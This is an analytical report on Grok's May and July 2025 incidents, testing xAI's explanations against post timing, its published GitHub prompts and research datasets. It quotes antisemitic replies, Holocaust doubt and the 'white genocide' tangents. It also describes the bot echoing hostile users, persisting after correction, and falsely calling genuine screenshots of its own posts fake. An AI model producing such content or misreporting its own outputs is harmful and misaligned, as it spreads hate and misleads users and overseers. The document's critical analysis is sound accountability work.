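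Willison wanted xAI's GitHub repository to update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would be a clear improvement on copying the files by hand, but it might still have missed the July fault, which arose when software added text to the prompt. The repository would contain only the prompt files, and catching added text requires a record of the full prompt sent to the model.

After Grok returned, it began posting replies that defended xAI's explanation. Its reply to one user said that "deprecated code" had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", and its reply to another called MechaHitler "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". These replies add no evidence for the explanation, because Grok could read xAI's apology on X.

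### What xAI did not disclose

xAI published no data from the ablations. Outsiders do not know how many threads the engineers tested, how they decided that a reply was hateful, or how often Grok still produced such replies once the three lines were gone. That last number matters most. If the hateful replies vanished, the prompt was necessary for them. If they fell only by half, something else was at work too, and the company's account left out a large part of the cause.

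xAI did not release the full text that the model received. It showed the old block of text that had been appended to the prompt, and it had published prompt files for the bot, but a real request on July 8 also included a thread and possibly search results. The order of these parts can also matter, because the appended block may have contradicted the regular prompt, leaving the model to resolve the conflict. One complete example, with the user's name removed, would have let researchers try to reproduce the failure on Grok and on other companies' models.

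xAI did not explain how an update could bring the old lines back. A setting may have pointed to the wrong template, or an engineer may have restored an earlier version of a file. These causes call for different safeguards, so without knowing the cause, outsiders cannot tell whether the refactoring fixed the problem.

The least excusable omission in xAI's explanation concerns the safeguards it promised in May. xAI said then that employees would be unable to "modify the prompt without review", in a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. In July, an update to the surrounding code changed the prompt. Either reviewers looked at the update and missed its effect on the prompt, or the promise covered only direct edits to the text. A test comparing the finished prompt before and after the update would have quickly exposed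 the extra lines, so either xAI had no such test or the test failed.

In May xAI had also promised a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock, but the first bad answers appeared at least 12 hours before xAI switched off the text replies. The update went live at 11 p.m. in California, which was 8 a.m. in Poland, and 80,000 Hours reports that Polish users were getting obscene replies about their politicians that same morning, before 3 a.m. Pacific time. xAI says it noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, yet it left the bot running for more than three hours after noticing them. A team on duty overnight might have missed insults in Polish, but it is harder to see how it missed the English posts that followed, when the bot repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

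That count comes from *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), which senators and representatives from both parties sent to Musk on July 21. They asked which checks xAI had actually introduced after May, what tests it ran before updating Grok, whether any of those tests covered antisemitism, and whether there had been warning signs, and they requested written answers by August 11. Although xAI had published its explanation ten days earlier, the letter dates the faulty update to July 4, the day Musk announced the improved Grok, and does not mention an upstream code path.

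## What the posts themselves show

xAI's two explanations predict different patterns in Grok's public replies. If somebody inserted an instruction about South Africa in May, the subject should have turned up under posts on any topic and vanished once xAI took the instruction out. If old prompt lines made the bot imitate the people around it in July, its hateful replies should cluster in threads that were already hateful, and they should fall within the 16 hours when those lines were active. Checking this takes no access to xAI's systems, only the posts, whatever came before them, and the times.

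### One subject under unrelated questions

On May 14 a baseball podcast asked Grok about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered and then, 404 Media reports, went into a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. Another user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Czopek reprints Grok's reply, which never mentions baseball. In it, Grok calls the genocide claim "highly debated", cites murder rates from the Afrikaner lobby group AfriForum and the song "Kill the Boer", and adds that South African courts and officials have called the claim "imagined". When users asked about HBO Max's name change or cuts to Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, Grok often said a few words on the topic before turning to South Africa, according to a Wired report that Platformer quotes.

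These questions were unrelated. The thread and the search results differed from one question to the next, so neither can be the cause. The cause must be something all the replies shared, either the prompt, the code that assembles it, or the model.

Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, suspected that xAI had amplified one concept inside the model, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. He saw "no other reasonable explanation" for Grok's obsession, and he thought such a change would be fast to make. If he is right that it would be fast, the speed of the episode is weaker evidence for a prompt edit than it first appears.

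The form of the replies is evidence against his explanation, though. Turning up a concept inside a model should shift the whole answer toward it, including the part about the shortstop. Grok often gave a normal answer and then a stock passage on South Africa, and it kept returning to the anti-apartheid chant, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, an NPR report, notes. A model does this when its instructions contain an extra point that it must cover. The pitcher reply, which contained no normal answer, fits either explanation.

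If the instruction that users extracted was genuine, it told Grok to accept the genocide as real. Grok raised the subject as instructed, but its pitcher reply also mentioned the officials who had rejected the claim, which suggests that the instruction did not fully override what the model had learned in training. *When AI goes full Nazi*, by OHPI, an Australian organization that monitors online hate, attributes the May replies to training data from far-right conspiracy sites. But a model trained on those sites would probably have argued for the claim more forcefully, and only when somebody asked about South Africa.

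### The Holocaust answer

Grok ignored the question in its South Africa replies, but the doubts it voiced about the Holocaust on May 15 read like a reply to a question about the death toll. In the answer that Czopek quotes, Grok attributed the figure of six million to records "often cited by mainstream sources" and was skeptical "without primary evidence", though it called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable".

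Grok then blamed a "programming error", a phrase the Guardian and TechCrunch both used in headlines on May 18, and linked it to the unauthorized change of May 14. But xAI described that change as directing one specific response on a political topic, and its statement does not mention the Holocaust. Grok's explanation can be true only if the inserted text was broader than xAI described and was still in the prompt on May 15.

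The South Africa replies had apparently stopped by the time Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll, presumably because xAI had restored the old prompt. If so, Grok gave that answer under the approved prompt, which does not fit xAI's statement. The answer may also have been a fluke, since a model that answers enough questions will sometimes write something terrible under any prompt. The press mostly quoted this one answer, so nobody outside the company knows how often Grok gave it.

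### Which July replies echoed a hostile thread

xAI's July account can be tested by looking at what users had written before Grok's first hateful sentence.

| Reply | What users had posted first | Did it echo the thread? |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish executives in Hollywood, July 6 | A vague hint, a neutral question, then a leading one | Partly |
| "Cindy Steinberg" and her surname, July 8 | A request to identify a person in a screenshot | Not the request |
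| "Steinberg" and "88" in other threads, July 8 | Nothing related | No |
| One group's "overrepresentation" in power, July 8 | A question about whether any individuals control the government | Partly |
| Hitler as the man to deal with the problem, July 8 | A far-right post and a loaded question | Yes |
| "MechaHitler", July 8 | Parody and baiting | Yes |
| Insults against Donald Tusk, July 8 | Unclear from the reports | Unclear |

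Grok's most famous reply, in which it called itself MechaHitler, is the least informative because Grok was continuing a joke that users had set up. MechaHitler is a character from the video game Wolfenstein, and OHPI counts the exchanges that led Grok to adopt the name among the "obvious parodies".

Grok often imitated the users it replied to. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects conversations with the reply bot from March to early October 2025 and examines by hand all 366 replies that an automatic detector had flagged as toxic. Few of these were unprompted, and most came after a user asked Grok to play a character or when Grok picked up a user's slang and swearing. In one thread a user swears at Grok, and Grok swears back while correctly explaining why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. This pattern supports xAI's claim that imitating users could lead the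 bot to post bad replies. But one of the insulting replies printed in the paper includes its date, March 17, almost four months before the update that xAI blamed. Unless the old instructions in that update were also active in March, they strengthened a habit that Grok already had.

The Hitler answer also fits the explanation that Grok was mirroring users. Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with the far right, had posted with delight about Grok's behavior. A user in his comments asked the leading question about a 20th-century figure, and the "problem" it referred to was Jewish people, according to Michigan Public. Elsewhere, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

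Hostile users did not always get antisemitic replies, however. Migliarini and colleagues also print an undated thread in which someone calls Grok an "unsouled machine" and asks how a cartoon heroine would handle "jewish subversion". Grok wrote cheerfully about the heroine but rejected the premise as "conspiracy stuff". Something had lowered its resistance by July 8, possibly an instruction to reflect the tone of a post.

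The "Cindy Steinberg" reply is harder for xAI to explain because nothing in the user's request invited an antisemitic remark. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reports that the user had asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot. Grok named her, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children, and added a remark about her surname that ended, as quoted by CBS News, "Every damn time, as they say". The phrase is an antisemitic meme that people post under Jewish surnames.

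Grok was also wrong about the woman. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, and the X account that Grok tagged seems to have had no connection with her. So the name came from the troll account, and the meme may have come from other users' comments on it. CBS News reports that people noticed Grok apparently taking its information from far-right trolls. If so, a version of xAI's account could still be right, in which Grok imitated posts that its software had collected rather than the person who asked. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* quotes xAI's concession that some of the posts its bot drew on "contained extremist views", but nobody outside the company knows which posts those were.

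Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok also began mentioning Steinberg in unrelated posts without prompting, and that it used the number "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without any context. Grok must have found Steinberg's name in live text, probably through a search of X. It could not have been mirroring those threads, because the name was not in them. It is also unlikely to have learned the name in training, because the troll appeared after the Texas floods, which had happened only days before. The "88" could have come from training, since it has been on the internet for decades.

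On the same Tuesday, a user asked Grok whether any individuals control the government. Zahn (2025), in *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed*, reports for ABC News that Grok described one group as overrepresented far beyond "their 2% population share", which is roughly the Jewish share of the American population. The question is a common opening for conspiracy theories, so the user may have been fishing for this answer, but Grok itself singled out the group.

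The insults against Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, are the best public evidence that the bot's behavior changed generally that day. They were obscene and partisan, had nothing to do with Texas or Jewish surnames, and reached Polish users within about four hours of the update. A new instruction that applied to every reply explains them, while a trolling campaign around one American thread does not. Judging how far they echoed the Polish users' own language would require the full threads.

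### Johnston's objection

The historian Angus Johnston disputed xAI's apology, which portrayed Grok as a bot that had taken on the hatred of the people it was talking to. He said Grok had started some of the antisemitism itself and continued while users pushed back.

The Steinberg exchanges largely bear him out. Grok first remarked on the surname after a neutral request, and several users told it that it had identified the wrong person. CBS News reports that Grok admitted the mistake several times but kept making antisemitic comments about the apparently fictional Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. Israel National News writes that Tuesday's antisemitic statements appeared "without clear prompts".

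The posts fit very poorly with Musk's explanation that Grok was "too compliant" and that users manipulated it. A bot that was only complying with users would have dropped the subject when they objected. Grok briefly agreed with them but soon returned to the subject.

The apology holds up somewhat better, because xAI blamed more than imitation. The instruction not to fear offending the politically correct might lead a model to make an ugly remark to someone who had not asked for one. But Johnston's objection does apply to imitation, which xAI explained in the most detail. xAI could reply that the model's input includes Grok's own earlier posts, so once Grok had written about the surname, an instruction to reflect the thread would keep leading it back to the subject. This explains why Grok persisted after users corrected it, but not why it made the first remark.

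xAI's remaining defense is that hostile text reached Grok from somewhere the users could not see, such as other comments, search results or an instruction hidden in a post. That may be true, and the Steinberg name did come from outside the model. It is also a defense that only xAI can prove, by publishing the full input for one of these replies.

### The sixteen hours

xAI's 16 hours began late on Monday, July 7, but Grok was already making antisemitic claims on Sunday.

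The Sunday thread began with a user who wrote that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know". According to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, a second person asked "once I know what?" Grok answered with "anti-white stereotypes, forced diversity, or historical revisionism". A user then asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and injected these subversive themes, and Grok replied "Yes, Jewish executives", in a longer passage that MS NOW quotes. That last question was leading, but Grok had introduced the anti-white theme itself when asked only "once I know what?"

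The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* dates the "Jewish executives" reply to Sunday, July 6. *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?* (Amin, 2025), from an Indian news site, has "Jewish Execs" in its headline and a publication time of 8:26 a.m. on July 7 in India, which was 7:56 p.m. on July 6 in California. A site can change a headline without changing the time, so this alone would be weak evidence. But iTiger's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes*, a repost of a news report, also dates a reply about "historical Jewish overrepresentation in studios" to July 6.

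| Event | Pacific time | Distance from the update |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest strange replies that users later collected | July 5 | About two days before |
| Complaint that Grok was calling a real screenshot fake | July 6, 5:31 p.m. | 29.5 hours before |
| Article on the "Jewish execs" reply | July 6, 7:56 p.m. | 27 hours before |
| Update goes live, according to xAI | July 7, 11 p.m. | |
| Obscene replies reach Polish users | July 8, before 3 a.m. | Less than 4 hours after |
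| xAI switches off text replies | July 8, 3:13 p.m. | 16 hours after |

The gap is too wide for a rounding error or a slightly early start to the update, so something else caused the Sunday replies. Possible causes include the unspecified improvements Musk announced on July 4 and xAI's edits that weekend to the bot's published prompt, which told it to treat the media's viewpoints as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. MS NOW adds that the company may have changed Grok in other ways privately. The Daily Dot's July 5 date refers to odd behavior generally, not necessarily to antisemitism.

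The change in Grok's answers was recent. eWeek reports that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, and NBC News found a similar contrast between earlier and later answers about Hollywood. Pretraining alone is therefore an unlikely cause, at least if the same Grok 3 was answering in June and July. New post-training and a new prompt both remain possible.

The weekend's replies leaned in different directions. In a July 6 post that Gizmodo quotes, Grok blamed Trump's budget cuts for deaths in the Texas floods, although users pointed out that the cuts had not yet taken effect. Musk was feuding with Trump at the time. The reply about Jeffrey Epstein in which Grok wrote as Musk also came before the Monday update, so the update cannot explain it. If that reply came from a different model, as Wyatt Walls suspected, xAI had switched models before the old lines came back.

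None of this refutes xAI's account of Tuesday. Grok's replies became much worse and apparently more numerous after 11 p.m. on Monday, and the Polish insults began soon afterwards. The Forward reports that when Grok was asked the Hitler question again on July 9, it answered "Nelson Mandela." xAI had changed more than one thing by then, so this is a very rough test, but the result is consistent with the claim that the old lines mattered.

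The timing of the posts weakens xAI's description of the episode, reported by The Decoder, as an isolated incident. By xAI's own dates, the deprecated instructions were not in the prompt on Sunday, yet one leading question was enough to make Grok blame Jewish executives for subversive films. On Tuesday, Grok used the same argument about overrepresentation when someone asked about the government. The update seems to have amplified a tendency Grok already had.

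### Grok's explanations of itself

Many users tried to settle these questions by asking Grok, which rarely works. For example, after its first-person answer about Epstein had spread and disappeared, Grok began replying that "the screenshot is fake", as Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports. It had already posted an apology for the same answer. MobileSyrup describes Grok calling the image "manipulated" several times before it acknowledged a "phrasing error".

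Calling Grok's denials lies overstates what the model can do. It has no record of its earlier replies, and a search may not find posts that X has removed. When asked whether it posed as its owner, it generates a likely answer, such as a denial. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still "predicting the next word".

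Grok's statements about itself are better evidence when they concern information the model had access to. It receives its system prompt as text, so it can sometimes reproduce a line of it. It receives no record of which engineer changed what, when a new version went live, or how its training went. Its July 8 remark about "an earlier model iteration" therefore has almost no value as evidence. The same is true of its descriptions of the MechaHitler post as "pure satire" and, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X*, a "sarcastic jab". The agreement between these two descriptions adds little, because satire is the obvious excuse.

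Matching answers from Grok are weaker evidence than matching accounts from separate witnesses, because the same model tends to make the same guess when given the same question. Grok can also read on X the explanations it recently gave other users. The Daily Dot reproduces a post claiming that Grok blamed Musk's tweaks, which were meant to "dial down the woke filters". Musk had been publicly complaining about Grok's politics for weeks, so the model could have written this without inside knowledge.

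Grok's matching statements about its instructions are stronger evidence when they share a detail nobody would guess, come from separate conversations, answer questions that don't contain the detail, and first appeared before anyone had posted the wording on X. Users found the February line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt, and xAI then confirmed it. Kreuder (2025) recounts in *Grok, Is This True?* that in May, Grok told users who asked about its South Africa posts that it had instructions. A model could easily guess that when people keep asking why it is obsessed with one subject. The reported clause telling it to raise the subject "even if the query is unrelated" is a much stranger thing to invent, and it describes exactly what the bot was doing. The evidence would be stronger if someone had collected these separate statements, with their times and the questions that prompted them.

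### What researchers saved

Two academic datasets overlap with the scandals. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, gathered a random sample of 169,137 pairs of user questions and Grok replies posted between March 7 and May 28, 2025. That averages about 2,000 pairs a day, enough to count the sampled replies that mentioned South Africa in each hour of May 14. A sudden jump soon after 3:15 a.m. Pacific time would support xAI's statement, and any earlier cases would count against it. The paper is about how people use Grok and does not examine the incident.

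Migliarini and colleagues cover both months in a dataset of 182,707 conversations and about 1.1 million posts. For most months they collected up to 300 conversations in every six-hour block, but they cut this to about 150 in July while they tested their software. At that rate they would have collected roughly 400 conversations from the 16 hours of the faulty update, a small sample of a very busy day.

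The study found no identity attacks among Grok's replies, which is surprising because its data includes July 8. The researchers warn that moderators may have removed the worst failures before the data was collected, and that the 0.09% toxicity rate is a lower bound. The detector probably also missed some of the failures that remained. It checked for specific kinds of abuse only in text that scored above 0.90 for general toxicity, and the Sunday reply about Jewish executives is written in the flat tone of a report, with no swearing or slurs.

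Deletion limits both projects. Bobek and colleagues excluded every pair in which the question or the reply was no longer available. Migliarini's team published the posts' ID numbers without their text, so researchers have to download the text from X and cannot recover anything that has disappeared. Because xAI deleted the offensive replies, any count of them from either collection will be a minimum.

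Screenshots fill some of the gap, but they are a biased sample. The median Grok reply in the first dataset had 44 views and no likes, while people shared the replies that reached the newspapers because they were shocking. A screenshot also tends to show one question and one answer, which hides any earlier coaxing, and anyone can forge one. Reports that quote a post before its deletion are more reliable, especially when several outlets give the same wording, as they do for the Steinberg and Hitler replies. These reports still cannot show how often Grok posted such replies. If X kept copies of the posts it removed, the complete threads are held by a company in the same group as xAI.

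## What the published prompts show

After the May scandal, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, and by May 16, 2025, it had opened a GitHub repository for them called grok-prompts. GitHub records the date and author of each saved change, known as a commit, along with the exact lines added or removed. Anyone can therefore compare the instructions xAI published in May with those it published in July.

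### What the repository covers

*Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese developer's post, reproduces the first files, which covered four products: the Grok 3 chat assistant, the search feature DeepSearch, the reply bot, and Grok Explain, which explains posts on X. By November xAI had added the prompt for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, and the text it inserts before requests sent through its paid API. *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, lists both. Researchers who test Grok through the API may therefore be testing it with some of xAI's instructions already in place.

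The license lets anyone copy the files, and SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed 500 copies of the repository in September 2026. If the company deleted or rewrote the history, some of those copies would still contain the old version.

Some of Grok's prompts are missing from the published set. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported after the July scandal that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for characters such as a romantic anime girl, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist was instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Users choose these characters, so their prompts reveal little about the reply bot. But xAI was still writing prompts that the public learned about only by accident.

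The published files are also templates, which software fills in to produce the finished prompt. The May file for the chat assistant, grok3_official0330_p1.j2, contains a condition named disable_search. Unless search has been turned off, the software adds a sentence telling Grok that it can search the web and X. A second condition, enable_memory, adds instructions about remembering earlier conversations. The repository does not show how xAI had set these conditions for a particular user on a particular day.

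### What a reader can check

A commit date shows when xAI recorded a change, which may not be when Grok started following it. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so a new line could have been live for minutes or days before it appeared there. Git, the software GitHub is built on, also lets the person making a commit choose its date. Willison did this openly in 2026 when he turned Anthropic's published prompts into a series of files with "fake git commit dates", so that readers could browse the changes in order. There is no sign that xAI backdated its commits.

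Users can partly check the published prompt against the one in use by getting Grok to recite its prompt and comparing the two. A close match is good evidence that Grok is using the published text, but weaker evidence that it has no other prompt text, because the model can leave things out.

xAI used to encourage this kind of checking. In February Babuschkin wrote that xAI did not protect its prompts because "users should be able to see" what it asks Grok to do. He later deleted the post, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out in July. Willison was passing on an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month, refused to show its prompt and sometimes stopped partway through printing it. He soon added that the cause might be a display fault, since the prompt contains formatting tags that the page apparently failed to show. Heavy might also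 have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search and printed that one. So even an apparently successful recital can be hard to interpret.

### The "politically incorrect" line, July 6 to July 15

On Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompts. One instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another instructed it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The time comes from The Verge, whose report survives in a repost, *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The Verge warned that xAI might also have made changes it did not publish.

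Fortune (2025) puts the change on Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI capabilities to the public. The Verge's time is so exact that it almost certainly comes from the commit. Hansen may have been describing when the change reached Grok, or he may have been a day off. Fortune also compared the new July lines, which told Grok to presume media bias, with the May prompt, which only warned it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

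If the line went live on Monday, it cannot have caused Sunday's reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood. The Verge puts the commit at 4:01 p.m. on Sunday in California, less than four hours before the Indian article about that reply appeared, so the reply could have come before or after the commit. The line was certainly public 31 hours before the update that xAI blamed.

Late on July 8, xAI removed the line from the published prompt. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*, a repost of a news report from that day, says that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, pointed this out on Bluesky. He suggested that the line might have caused Grok's behavior and noted that other recent changes were still there. xAI was deleting antisemitic posts that evening and published its explanation three days later. The removal was probably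 a precaution. It shows that someone at the company suspected the line, or at least did not want to defend it that night.

Accounts of what happened next differ because some describe the Grok 3 prompt and others the Grok 4 prompt. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on July 9, with its own prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found that this prompt allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, and noted that xAI had recently removed the same permission from Grok 3. Copies of the Grok 4 prompt containing the permission were circulating by July 11. So users found it there at most three days after xAI removed it from the Grok 3 prompt, and xAI may never have removed it from the Grok 4 prompt.

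A copy labeled *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025) has a stricter version, which requires politically incorrect claims to be substantiated "with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The instruction about the media is also different, and Grok is now to presume bias in X users' viewpoints too.

It is less clear whether the line returned to the reply bot's own prompt. Willison (2025) identified two commits behind xAI's mid-July fixes for Grok 4, which had been giving its surname as "MechaHitler" and looking up Musk's opinions. One added a sentence requiring responses to come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The other changed a separate file, grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2, so that Grok would not trust outside sources about its own identity.

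MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes the independent analysis sentence and the politically incorrect line together and attributes both to Grok 4. But Willison places the independent analysis sentence in a different file from the one he links to the surname fix, and MediaPost's version of the politically incorrect line lacks the demand for empirical evidence. If MediaPost was quoting a single file, the politically incorrect line was in a second prompt by mid-July, and the reply bot's prompt is an obvious candidate. MediaPost may also have combined two files or shortened the quotation.

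The Decoder's report on the apology does not settle this either. The new instructions it describes, such as presuming bias on X and trusting Grok's own "knowledge and values", closely match the July 13 copy of the Grok 4 prompt. They may have been in the bot's prompt too, but they are weak evidence that the bot's prompt contained the politically incorrect line.

### Two instructions that sound alike

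News reports often confuse this published line with the one xAI blamed. The Decoder, for example, wrote that the outdated instructions had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. That wording comes from the published line, whereas the instruction in xAI's apology was about offending people who are politically correct.

| | Published line | Line that xAI blamed |
|---|---|---|
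| Wording | "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" |
| Condition | Claims must be well substantiated | None in the line itself |
| Source of the text | The GitHub repository | xAI's apology |
| Start | July 6, 4:01 p.m. Pacific, on GitHub | July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific, according to xAI |
| End | Late on July 8, on GitHub | About 3 p.m. Pacific on July 8, according to xAI |
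| Blamed by xAI | No | Yes |

Until the apology, the published line was the only one that anyone outside xAI could see, and it seemed to explain the posts. PolitiFact and other outlets reported it alongside Musk's announcement of an improved Grok. When xAI then blamed an instruction with nearly the same wording, many readers must have mistaken it for the published one.

The published line concerns the content of Grok's claims and requires good evidence for them. A model following it might write a calm paragraph about which groups are overrepresented in which industries and treat this requirement as met, since no one else checks whether the evidence is good enough. The line that xAI blamed concerns Grok's attitude toward people, and it permits a model to be rude without citing anything.

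The posts roughly follow this division. Sunday's Hollywood reply was written like a report, and by xAI's dates only the published line could have been in the prompt by then. The jeering about surnames and the praise of Hitler came on Tuesday, when the old lines were also active. This does not prove that either line caused the posts, since Musk had announced other changes that weekend. But xAI's apology covers only Tuesday's posts, which is easy to miss if the two lines are treated as one.

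Assuming the published prompt was the one in use, Grok had both a request for evidence and permission to offend for most of the 16 hours, and probably all of them. The combination may have been worse than either instruction alone, but xAI did not say whether it tested this.

### The lines that were never published

Willison searched the repository's history for the line about offending the politically correct and did not find it. By xAI's own account, Grok was following that instruction on July 8. The company had never published it, although it had promised less than two months earlier to publish its prompts.

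The missing line does not refute xAI's explanation, because the published history begins in mid-May 2025 and would not include a line that xAI retired in April. But if xAI regularly used the line at any time after mid-May, it was running a prompt that it did not publish.

In both scandals, the text that xAI held responsible is missing from the public record. The files xAI released in May were for the restored prompt, and readers noticed that they did not mention South Africa. On May 19 The Decoder wrote that the prompts responsible for Grok's answers were on GitHub. That could be true of the approved prompt, which may have contributed to the Holocaust answer, but not of the instruction that xAI blamed for the "white genocide" replies.

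A harmless-looking prompt file on GitHub is poor evidence that Grok's live prompt was harmless on a given day. An objectionable instruction in the file is much better evidence that Grok's live prompt included it, because xAI had little reason to publish an embarrassing instruction that it was not using. The line about politically incorrect claims is strong evidence of this kind, since xAI wrote it, published it, and included it in the prompt for its next model.

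### Did xAI think the line was harmless?

xAI could have kept the line because its tests had cleared it. By July 11 the company had finished its ablations and blamed three other lines. If its engineers had removed the old block, left the regular prompt alone and seen the hateful replies stop, they would have had good reason to put the published line back. An instruction to make well-supported claims is also much easier to defend than one to imitate whatever a thread contains.

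Alternatively, the fix may have been partial, with xAI removing the lines behind the worst posts but keeping a milder one that pushed Grok in the same direction. Sunday's reply about Jewish executives supports this, since it came before the old lines were active. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* also supports it, reporting a Times test in which Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions by July 11. However, moving right is not the same as becoming antisemitic, and the published prompt had changed in several ways by then.

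The July 13 wording is the best clue to what xAI thought. xAI would have had little reason to add a demand for empirical evidence within days of Grok 4's release if it had considered the line harmless. The new wording appears to respond to claims like the one Grok made about Hollywood, which rested on a stereotype and a few names. xAI also told Grok to presume that the views of X users, whom it had been imitating on July 8, were biased.

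But xAI did not remove the line permitting politically incorrect claims, though it could have done so in minutes. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and the line was one of the few visible steps he had taken to change that. The most likely explanation is that xAI wanted Grok to make such claims, knew that permitting them carried some risk, and tried to reduce the risk with stricter wording. This is consistent with xAI's apology, since the line could be risky without having caused the posts of July 8. But it means that the apology described the faulty instructions and not the political direction xAI had chosen for Grok.

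### An outsider's edit and the state of the repository

Anyone with a GitHub account can submit a pull request, a proposed change to a public repository. The change takes effect there only if someone with the necessary rights accepts it. Soon after xAI published its prompts in May, people discussing the files online pointed out that South Africa came up in one place, the repository's third pull request. Reports that xAI briefly accepted a hostile edit of this kind are unconfirmed.

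If they are true, the mistake was embarrassing for a company that had just promised stricter review, but it probably did not affect Grok. xAI was copying prompts by hand from its own systems to GitHub, so an edit on GitHub would not have reached the bot unless someone copied it into xAI's systems.

xAI stopped updating its public repository of Grok's prompts. In late October 2025, SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed the last update as September 2. The next update came on November 18. The encyclopedia article *Grok (chatbot)* dates the release of Grok 4.1 to the day before. In September 2026 the page still listed November 18 as the latest update, although the company had updated the code for X's feed and its coding tool that month.

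By then the company had released Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. At least one of them probably needed a new prompt, since the May file for the chat assistant begins by identifying the model as Grok 3, built by xAI. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, still describes it as "actively updated" but gives the last commit as six months old and rates the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive". The number of open comments and proposed edits on GitHub rose from 71 in the autumn of 2025 to 93 a year later. The public could still comment on xAI's prompts, as the company had promised in May, but the newest prompt in the repository was ten months old.

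xAI's reputation for openness faded accordingly. In May 2025 The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* counted xAI and Anthropic among the very few major AI companies that had made their system prompts public. In November the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI with regular releases, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing comparable. By April 2026 Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products.

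## Experiments that change only the prompt

To measure how much Grok's instructions contributed to its posts, someone has to ask the same model the same questions under different instructions and compare the answers. xAI did this privately in July 2025, and the New York Times did it two months later with publicly available prompts.

### The New York Times replay

The Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago that runs opinion surveys. According to The Decoder, reporters sent these questions to Grok through the paid interface with the system prompts xAI had used at different dates, in effect recreating older versions of the chatbot. They repeated the questions because a model's answers vary between attempts. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) puts the total at thousands of responses.

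One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which permitted politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, it answered that data and analysis "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

By the July 11 version, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage reprinted by the statistics blog FlowingData. Out of 41 questions, that is at least 21 answers that moved right and about 14 that moved left. The prompts therefore moved nearly every answer, but many moved in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted.

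The prompt lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims mention neither taxes nor abortion, so the split between subjects probably came from something the model had learned. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times, "It's not that easy to control." The model seems to have leanings already, and how far an answer moves depends on both those leanings and the prompt.

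The Times also put the questions to a version for businesses that runs without X's editorial instructions. The Decoder calls it "Unprompted Grok" and reports that its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. It concludes that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. This is a fair conclusion for the survey answers, and it helps xAI in one respect, because the model did not lean far to the right without those instructions. "Unprompted" may be slightly too strong, since xAI inserts some text before requests to the paid interface.

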